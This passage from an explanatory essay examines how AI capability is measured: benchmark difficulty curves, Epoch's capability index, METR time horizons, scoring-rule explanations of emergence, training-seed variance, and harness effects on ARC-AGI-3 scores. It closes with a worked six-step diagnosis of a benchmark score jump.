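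The formula doesn't account for guessing. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25% however weak it is, and the formula converts that score to a capability 1.1/α below the benchmark's difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, says that Epoch adds parameters to correct for guessing and for ceilings below 100%.

### What joining benchmarks repairs

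FrontierMath doesn't separate weak models from very weak ones, since both score 0%, and WinoGrande doesn't separate strong models from very strong ones, since both get nearly everything right. Putting the two benchmarks on one scale helps because some models score well away from 0% and 100% on several overlapping tests. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at medium effort with 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath. A model with scores like these helps show how much harder FrontierMath is than OTIS Mock AIME.

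Combining benchmarks on a common scale can remove a stall. Suppose models take both the gap benchmark and the cluster benchmark. As their ability rises from 2 to 4, their scores stall on the gap benchmark but rise rapidly on the cluster benchmark, whose items all have difficulties inside the gap. The combined scale can therefore show the progress.

Combining benchmarks doesn't help if none of them has items of medium difficulty. The same problem occurs at the top of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cautions that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models do well on them and most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

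### A benchmark with two clusters

A single S-shaped curve can't represent the gap benchmark, whose score rises, stalls at 50% and rises again. If we fit one curve to its scores at abilities θ from −2 to 8, the best fit has a slope of about 0.42 and a difficulty of 3. This curve predicts 40% at θ = 2 and 60% at θ = 4, but the actual scores are 49% and 51%.

The error then affects the models' estimated capabilities. The table shows the capability that best matches each score when the curve is held fixed. The last column shows the capability that best matches both that score and the score on the even benchmark, which has a slope of 0.8 and a difficulty of 3.

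| True ability | Score on the gap benchmark | Capability from the gap benchmark | Capability from both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.1% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 50.9% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 56.0% | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 75.0% | 5.6 | 5.9 |

A capability scale built from the gap benchmark alone shows the same stall and jump. Its last step is about 24 times as large as its first, although true ability rises by one unit each time. Adding the even benchmark reduces that ratio to about 2.2. With dozens of benchmarks, most of the distortion should average out unless many of them have a gap at the same difficulty level.

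If a benchmark's questions fell into an easy cluster and a hard cluster, scores would be above the fitted curve just before the midpoint and below it just after. The paper's two examples of poor fit don't show this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Specialisation by developer explains these results more naturally than gaps in difficulty do. Elsewhere the fit is fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average.

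### How uncertainty grows near the ceiling

A benchmark works like a sensor that is sensitive only over part of its range. If a score has a standard error of s, the standard error of the capability we read off the curve is approximately

s / (α · p · (1 − p))

where p is the score and the denominator is the slope of the curve at that point. Here are the errors for a benchmark with α = 1 whose scores have a standard error of 3 points in the middle of the range:

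| Score | Error if the noise stays at 3 points | Error if the noise is only sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 3.03 | 0.60 |

The last column is smaller because sampling noise shrinks as a score nears 100%. Noise from different prompts and test set-ups may shrink less, so real errors probably lie between the two columns. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the error equals less than three months of progress at a score of 50%, and six to fourteen months at 95%.

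This calculation fails badly on a benchmark with two clusters. The curve fitted to the gap benchmark is steepest at 50%, so 3 points of noise seem to cause an error of only 0.29 units. But the real score barely changes with ability near 50%. Scores of 47% and 53% correspond to true abilities of about 1.4 and 4.6, so the real error is about 1.6 units, more than five times as large. An index that relies on the fitted curve would overstate the precision of a stalled score.

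### Difficulty measured in human time

METR's scale gets task difficulty from people instead of from models' results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. Where no reliable times exist, use experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
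2. Run the AI model six times on each task.
3. Fit a logistic curve to its success rate as a function of the logarithm of human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the human time and h the model's horizon, the curve is

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

This is again the two-parameter item curve, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability, except that each model, rather than each item, has its own slope β. With base-2 logarithms and a β of 0.7, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 67% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks.

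The horizon isn't the time an AI model can work without help. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

When task difficulty is measured by how long people take, a gap in difficulty should produce a wide confidence interval instead of a plateau. Suppose a test has only tasks that take people a few minutes and tasks that take several days, and a model's time horizon grows from one hour to two. Its average score barely changes. But the human times still place the two groups far apart, and any horizon between them fits the results about equally well.

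METR's tasks have no such gap in difficulty. Lewis plots the logarithm of the horizon against the plain share of tasks completed and finds a nearly straight line, as expected for a benchmark with an even spread of difficulties. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points, so the average score on these tasks already shows much the same trend as the horizon.

Human time is still an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for a model. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If human time fully determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have mixed results on nearly all of these tasks, because they are close to its horizon, which was 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time.

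### Two task sets under one curve

The line in Lewis's plot bends slightly at a score of about 25%, roughly where the tasks change from SWAA, a set of very short software tasks, to HCAST, a set of longer ones. He suspects that success falls more steeply with difficulty on HCAST than on SWAA, because a long task requires many short steps to go right. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task with n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Raising p from 95% to 98% adds 3 percentage points to the success rate on a one-step task and 31 on a 20-step task.

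A single logistic curve can't fit both sets well. If all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks are changed to successes, its horizon drops by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A model can therefore get a lower horizon for being more reliable on easy tasks.

### Too few long tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

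| Model | 50% horizon in minutes | Confidence interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 2.3 |

As with any benchmark, the upper limits are proportionally closest to the estimates in the middle of the range. Adding long tasks brought them much closer at the top, where the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times the estimate with the old tasks.

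Even 31 long tasks give an imprecise measurement, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose they all take people 16 hours and β is again 0.7. A model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of them and one with a 32-hour horizon on 67%. The standard error for 31 tasks is about 9 points, so the 17-point gain from doubling the horizon is less than two standard errors. Repeating the runs helps little when a model always passes some tasks and always fails others.

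Modelling choices also matter most where data are scarce. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values) lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The figures in the table predate this correction.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

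*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* goes further, arguing that the intervals are too wide to separate models with obviously different abilities. Its example is GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were released 15 months apart but have substantially overlapping intervals. This overlap is weak evidence that the models can't be separated, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and both models attempt largely the same ones. An easier set of tasks would raise both horizons, so their ratio is more certain than either horizon alone. The criticism is stronger when applied to how far ahead the newest model is.

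One of the original paper's main authors also thinks that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, according to a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026).

### When the set of tests changes

A plain average over benchmarks changes whenever somebody replaces one of them. For example, an index that averages benchmarks 1 to 3 would change if its publisher replaced the easiest with a harder one.

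| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | Old index (1 to 3) | New index (2 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 95% | 90% | 60% | 20% | 81.7% | 56.7% |
| Later | 97% | 93% | 70% | 45% | 86.7% | 69.3% |

The earlier model scores 25 points lower on the new index than on the old one, although the model itself hasn't changed. If a chart used the old index for the earlier model and the new one for the later model, it would show a decline of 12 points, even though the later model is better on every benchmark. The measured improvement between the two models also grows from 5 points on the old index to nearly 13 on the new one.

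Epoch's formula corrects for the first problem by assigning hard benchmarks a high difficulty, so low scores on them don't count as low capability. When Epoch's researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the estimated pace of improvement in the best models stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. The starting date also affected the estimate, which fell from 0.55 to 0.42 when they included the sparse data from before 2023.

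METR's update is a real example of a changed task set. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4's fell 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The ratio between their horizons therefore grew from 16 to 59, or by almost two doublings, although neither model had changed. METR also switched to different testing software, but found that this accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in horizons.

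The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 to 131 days, which means about 26% more doublings per year. The two estimates don't use exactly the same models, though. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The scale protects against a stall caused by a gap in task lengths, but its results still depend on which tasks of each length it includes.

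### Did progress speed up in 2024?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the best models' rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's original data also suggest that the time horizon's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four. The index uses mostly different tests from METR's, so the two results appear to be independent evidence that progress sped up.

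Lewis doubts that it is. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which are especially good at these tasks, appeared in the same year. The tests may therefore have shifted toward the skills that were improving fastest. METR's tasks could have had a similar effect, because the best models moved from the SWAA range into the HCAST range at about the same time.

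Steeper benchmarks alone wouldn't mislead the index, since the formula gives each benchmark its own slope. Lewis's explanation also depends on the shift in skills, and he concedes that a real acceleration, correctly measured by the formula, would fit the data equally well. The timing fits neither explanation well, because the estimated break comes several months before the first reasoning models.

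Epoch's method for detecting the break also falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. The speed-up in the index is therefore modest evidence on its own, and METR's data add less than they would if the two scales were fully independent.

### Does ability have a natural unit?

Claims that progress is steady or accelerating need a scale on which equal intervals mean equal improvements. Temperature in degrees Celsius is such a scale. Benchmark results can't provide one by themselves. If we define u = e^θ and v = e^b, the item curve without guessing becomes

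σ(a(θ − b)) = u^a / (u^a + v^a)

We can therefore call u the model's ability and v the item's difficulty, and every prediction stays the same. Here are five models on three scales:

| Scale | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Steady |
| e^θ | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 | 148 | Accelerating |
| ln θ | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | Slowing |

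Stretching only the part of the scale between 3 and 4 would instead create a jump between the third and fourth models. The order of the models is the same on every scale.

The index and the time horizon differ in almost exactly this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that a model's horizon in minutes is approximately

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with the formula explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini at high effort 2.16 and GPT-5 at high effort 2.65, which puts o1-mini about halfway between the other two. The formula converts these values to horizons of 4, 30 and 181 minutes. In minutes, o1-mini is only 15% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The same three models show steady progress on one scale and rapid acceleration on the other.

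Lewis argues that neither scale measures ability itself. On the index, the size of each interval comes from the assumed S-shaped curve. Under that curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark requires twice the capability gain of going from 50% to 60%. If scores rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the two gains would be equal. Epoch's researchers found that such a line fitted the data just as well.

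The broad trend depends much less on the choice of curve. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, and Lewis expects most reasonable curves to show a similar trend over several years. But a claim that one release was a bigger advance than another can easily depend on the curve.

### Replies to the objection

Epoch AI says the index's absolute values are meaningless but its scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. This is hard to check against people's impressions. On the index, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0, although many people found the first more impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step less noticeable, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable. Lewis thinks the step sizes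 mostly result from the model's assumptions.

Anchoring difficulty to human time is a better answer, because time has a true zero and meaningful ratios. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task whatever curve we fit. But the measured time depends on who attempts the task. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors on tasks from the engineers' everyday work. If faster workers shortened all tasks by the same factor, every horizon would shrink by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time is therefore safer to interpret than any single horizon.

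The anchor makes the unit concrete, but it doesn't make the unit a measure of ability. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case exponential growth in the horizon would correspond to steady growth in ability. In the data he uses, the horizon rises from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. He points out that if every minute counted as an equal step, this gain of 426 minutes would be a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings.

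Commenters on Lewis's essay mostly accepted the argument. One wrote that nearly everybody who works on these metrics agrees with it, and another wrote that the index and the horizon express the same progress in different units. Lewis prefers narrower questions, such as whether AI increases the number of cyberattacks, and considers economic indicators the least bad general measure.

If newer models keep beating older ones on other tests of the same skills while a benchmark's scores stall, their ability has risen on any scale that preserves the models' order. To say that it rose at a constant pace, we also have to choose a unit, such as logits on a fitted curve or doublings of the time humans need for a task, and a horizontal axis to measure the pace against.

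## How can a composition effect be told from other causes?

If a model keeps improving on other tests while its score on one benchmark stalls, an uneven spread of question difficulty is a natural explanation. A harsh scoring rule, an abrupt change inside the model or a new test set-up can produce the same curve in the overall score, but the four causes affect individual questions differently.

| Cause | Items during the stall | Items during the jump |
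|---|---|---|
| Composition effect | Success rises on the few medium items and stays near zero on the hard ones | Many hard items improve at once, each along an ordinary item curve |
| Harsh scoring rule | Models get more steps right on items that still earn no credit | The same items start to earn credit |
| Real discontinuity | The affected items don't improve, even on a fine-grained score | Items that need the same skill switch from failure to success, in some training runs and not in others |
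| Changed measurement | No fixed pattern | An unchanged model also scores differently under the new conditions |

### Harsh scoring rules

Suppose a model earns credit on a ten-step task only if it gets every step right, as with long software tasks. If errors are independent and the model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of credit is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
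|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 points to the score, and raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring of this kind may explain many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had collected. In their illustration, the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N:

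p(N) = e^(−(N/c)^α)

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one. If an answer has L tokens and all must be right, the expected score is

p(N)^L = e^(−L · (N/c)^α) = p(N / L^(1/|α|))

The last step, which isn't in the paper, shows that the scoring rule moves the whole curve to models L^(1/|α|) times as large without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. With α = −0.5, a model needs 100 times as many parameters to score as well on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. A long answer is then a harder item, and a benchmark that mixes the two lengths has two clusters in its difficulty profile. So the scoring rule and the composition effect are partly the same explanation. Partial credit shows whether the rule is involved. If it is, the share of correct tokens rises on items that still score zero.

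Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers earned credit, scores stayed low and then rose sharply as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance, which a small test can easily hide. For example, a model with 60% accuracy per step gets 0.6% of ten-step tasks right, so on a test of 100 such tasks it will score zero more than half the time.

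The three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% from the first section also fit this explanation. If the answers have three digits and errors are independent, the scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. The scores alone don't favour this explanation over the earlier one, that the questions are equally difficult.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps on BIG-Bench appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics, and that two metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases Wei had labelled by hand. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the correct option has the highest probability. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the second metric with the Brier score, and the jumps in LaMDA models' scores disappeared. They also created jumps in the scores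 of image models that had been improving smoothly, for example by counting a reconstructed image only if its error fell below a cutoff.

Part of this analysis used an existing emergence score, which divides the total rise by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring models. A composition effect also produces high scores. For models with abilities of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the score is 7.1 on the gap benchmark and 3.8 on the even one.

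Some jumps may also be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, but the product is about 88,000, which is still enough for a few to look like jumps by luck. They also stress that they aren't claiming real emergence is impossible.

### Replies to the scoring explanation

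*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes one reply that some abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the metric is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change suddenly at the same time. This agreement is reassuring, but the measures aren't independent because they come from the same text, and small models may not be a good guide to large ones. Berti and colleagues conclude in their survey that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others.

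The choice of continuous score matters as well. Here are three scores for the gap benchmark, where p is the probability of a correct answer:

| Ability θ | Accuracy | Average of −(1 − p)² | Average of ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.1% | −0.500 | −4.0 |
| 3 | 50.0% | −0.498 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 50.9% | −0.482 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 56.0% | −0.388 | −1.1 |
| 6 | 75.0% | −0.125 | −0.3 |

The squared score, which Wu and Lo used, stalls and jumps just as accuracy does. The logarithmic score rises steadily through the stall, because it reflects the change from one success in 3,000 to one in 400 on a hard item, and then rises more slowly during the jump. So if a jump disappears under a logarithmic score, the scoring rule didn't necessarily cause it, since a jump caused by a composition effect would disappear too. A jump that remains under a squared score doesn't prove that anything abrupt happened inside the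 model.

### Jumps that differ between training runs

Researchers can look for a real discontinuity by training the same model many times from different random starting points (seeds). If ability grows smoothly and the seed matters little, the runs should score about the same. If models either learn a skill or don't, their scores should split into two groups.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports experiments of this kind. The researchers trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained each model size with 200 random seeds, or 250 for a counting task. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful group and a failing one. As models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The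 exception was that highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models reached a minimum size, which was three layers when the researchers varied depth and two attention heads per layer when they varied width.

An example shows why published charts would look abrupt. Suppose that runs score either 0% or 100%, and the chance of success at five successive model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs rises in a straight line. But a developer who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 100%, and different developers will see it at different sizes. Most of the others will see scores go up and down.

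The two groups of runs remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. This rules out the scoring rule as the only cause. It also helps address the problem that steep item curves can split runs into two groups even if their abilities follow a single bell curve. On the cluster benchmark, this happens when the average ability is 3 and the standard deviation across runs exceeds about 0.7.

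Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer of two Qwen2.5 models. They did this 80 times for each condition, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. The table gives the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | Accuracy across the 80 runs |
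|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

With 10% MMLU questions, the larger model (1.5 billion parameters) always reached about 25% or more. The smaller model's split was also statistically significant on a continuous loss (p < 0.001), but its ordinary training loss showed only one group.

This is decent evidence that runs can diverge, but the skill they diverged on is modest. Guessing on MMLU scores 25%, so the runs near 0% had failed to produce valid answers, and many of the successful ones had learned little more than the format. The 80 runs also share nearly all their pre-trained weights, so separate full training runs could vary more or less than these did.

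*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) fills part of that gap with fully trained Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Capabilities appeared abruptly, at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task needs, meaning which earlier words to draw on. Ten runs can reveal two groups, but they are too few to estimate the chance of success precisely. If five of ten succeed, the true chance could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

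If a composition effect were the cause, runs of the same size would instead have similar scores on the hard items, and success on each item would rise over a range of model sizes.

### One model with two scores

A score can also jump without any change in the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in September 2026. The two scores came from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

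The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well, since Astra got 62.7% at the "max" setting and 99.9% at "high". The full results allow a comparison at equal effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

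At equal effort, scores differ by 36 to 81 points between the two harnesses. Raising effort from "none" to "max" multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by similar factors, 3.1 with the Standard harness and 2.4 with the other. Effort seems to matter only with the Standard harness partly because scores with the other are near 100% and have little room to rise.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models are tested on the same harness, the improvement is 55 points instead of 92.

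Sol would also have done better with other settings. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and compacting its conversations tripled its results. If Sol's 7.8% had tripled too, the jump from Sol to Astra with these features would be about 77 points. The jump therefore has no single correct size, but it is big in both harnesses.

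ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms and now labels both kinds of result on its leaderboard. A trend chart could use either kind, as long as it used the same kind for every model.

Item-level results could show what the harness changed. If the extra points come mostly from games with many turns, better memory is a likely reason. If they come mostly from the games people find hardest, regardless of length, the harness probably helps in some other way.

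### Smooth averages of abrupt changes

The reverse mistake is to infer from a smooth average that models learn smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how a smooth curve can come from many sudden changes. They make three assumptions:

1. A model's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not.
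2. Models learn the most useful skills first, so a larger model has simply got further down the same list.
3. The share of text that needs the k-th skill falls as a power law, in proportion to k^(−(α+1)), with α > 0.

If each missing skill costs the same loss wherever the text needs it, the excess loss after n skills is proportional to

Σ_(k>n) k^(−(α+1)) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α)/α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, so the excess loss falls as N^(−α). This is the smooth power law that researchers observe, even though each term in the sum disappears abruptly.

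Suppose a model needs a fixed number of training examples to learn each skill. With D examples in total, it learns every skill whose share of the examples is above a threshold proportional to 1/D. The number of skills learned, n, therefore grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues tested this with a toy dataset of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The subtasks appear with power-law frequencies (α = 0.4). In small neural networks, loss on each subtask dropped suddenly at its own scale, while the average loss followed a power law.

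Michaud and colleagues also measured the loss of Pythia language models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, loss fell sharply at one model size, but on most it fell across several sizes. The spread-out improvement could mean that most tokens depend on many skills. It could equally mean that learning is gradual, which they concede may be the simpler explanation. Because they had only one training run per size, some of the sharp drops may be noise. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

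The toy dataset shows that a smooth average doesn't rule out abrupt learning. It is not yet known how much of language modelling works this way.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that performance on a benchmark task rises gradually if the skills it needs are spread along the list, and jumps if they are close together or if it needs only one. The positions of skills on the list play the same role as the difficulties of items in the difficulty profile. A jump can therefore be a composition effect and still consist of abrupt changes.

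You can't even tell from an average how steep the item curves are. On the cluster benchmark, success on every item rises gradually along σ(2(θ − 3)). Suppose that on a second benchmark, each item switches from certain failure to certain success at its own difficulty. If the share of items with difficulties below θ is σ(2(θ − 3)), the two benchmarks have the same average score at every ability. You can tell them apart by testing a model twice on the same items. At θ = 3, its two results will differ on about half of the items in the first benchmark and on none in the second.

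### Group learning curves

Psychologists have faced this problem with learning curves. In 1956, William Estes warned that infinitely many kinds of individual curve could produce the same group average. Glautier (2013), in *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)*, explains mathematically that this happens because the average of several curves generally differs from the curve with average parameters. He adds that the mix of easy and hard parts in a task also shapes the curve and can produce quick early gains followed by slower ones.

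Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each jumped from about 50% correct to nearly 100% in a single block of six trials. The jump came at a different time for each learner, at block 50 on average. The group average therefore rose gradually over 100 blocks, even though no individual learner's score did.

Smith and Ell recovered the jumps by aligning the learners' results at the block where each learner began a long run of at least 83% correct, then averaging them. They did the same with people who had to discover a rule for sorting striped patterns into two categories. Accuracy was 56% before that point and 97% after it, and most of the change occurred between two successive blocks.

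This method can exaggerate a jump because it picks out the moment when scores became high. Smith and Ell tested for this using simulated learners of known accuracy, and found almost no distortion at accuracies like those of the human participants. The risk is greater with benchmark items. If an evaluator aligns each item's results at the first model that solves it, the success rate will by construction be 0% before that model and 100% at that model, even if every model has the same 50% chance of solving the item.

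Individual learning is not always abrupt. It is more likely to be abrupt when people learn a simple rule, since the rule can occur to them all at once. In Glautier's data on predicting outcomes, some participants found the solution immediately, some found it after several trials, and some improved slowly. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 curves from four cognitive tasks. Several smooth pieces fitted the curves better than one did, often with a brief drop in performance where a new piece began. Harris found that rats often started to respond late and then improved fairly gradually. A model in which learning grows steadily but responding begins only above a threshold fitted their behaviour as well as the alternative did. A late start can thus hide steady progress, as a harsh scoring rule can.

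### Six checks, in order

Suppose a developer trains three models, P, Q and R, each with a hundred times as much compute as the last. On a benchmark with 200 open questions, their published scores are 48%, 51% and 88%. To explain the 37-point jump, an evaluator can go through six checks, starting with the easiest.

**1. Were the models tested on the same items with the same harness?** R was tested with a new harness, and ten answer keys were repaired after Q's test. When all three models are scored with the repaired keys and the old harness, they get 49%, 53% and 80%. The new harness therefore accounts for 8 points of the jump and the repairs for 2, which leaves 27 points to explain.

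**2. Which items account for the gain?** The evaluator groups the items by how often people solve them and divides the hard ones by type.

| Items | Number | P solves | Q solves | R solves | Contribution to Q–R gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Hard, mixed topics | 50 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 12.0 |
| Hard, ten steps | 20 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3.0 |
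| Hard, circuit diagrams | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 9.0 |
| All | 200 | 98 | 106 | 160 | 27.0 |

Hard items contribute 24 of the 27 points. A composition effect would produce this pattern, but so could a harsh scoring rule or a newly learned skill.

**3. Do the curves for each bin fit steady growth?** The number of medium items solved rises from 0 to 5 to 10, so ability probably kept growing during the stall, although ten items is a small sample. If the models' abilities are 2, 4 and 6, they should solve 0.03%, 1.8% and 50% of items with a difficulty of 6 and a discrimination of 2. The results on the 50 hard items on mixed topics match this. The circuit items fit less well. R's 90% success rate puts their difficulty at about 4.9, so Q should have solved about three of them and had only a 5% chance of solving none.

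**4. What does a finer score show?** On the ten-step items, the share of correct steps rises from 60% to 75% to 90%, so steady progress under an all-or-nothing rule explains those results. On the other hard items, the finer score is the average log-probability of the correct answer. For mixed topics it rises from −8.0 to −4.0 to −0.7, which fits steady growth. For circuit diagrams it goes from −8.1 to −7.9 to −0.2. Q's score of −7.9 shows almost no hidden progress there, although the item curve predicts about −2.0.

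**5. Do repeated training runs agree?** The developer trains eight more models like R from different seeds. All eight solve between 20 and 30 of the 50 mixed items. On the circuit items, five models solve 17 to 19 and three solve none. Some runs therefore learn to read circuit diagrams and others don't. If R had not learned to, it would have scored 71% instead of 80%.

**6. What happens between Q and R?** The developer trains a model with ten times Q's compute. It solves six of the mixed items, as the item curve predicts for an ability of 5. On circuit diagrams, it could again solve nearly all or none, so its total score would be about 68% or 59%. Several models in this range would show whether scores on the mixed items rise gradually or only seemed to because there was no model between Q and R.

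The harness accounts for 8 of the original 37 points, repaired keys for 2, the ten-step scoring rule for 3 and the circuit skill for 9. The remaining 15 points, about 40% of the jump, fit a composition effect.

### What aggregate scores leave open

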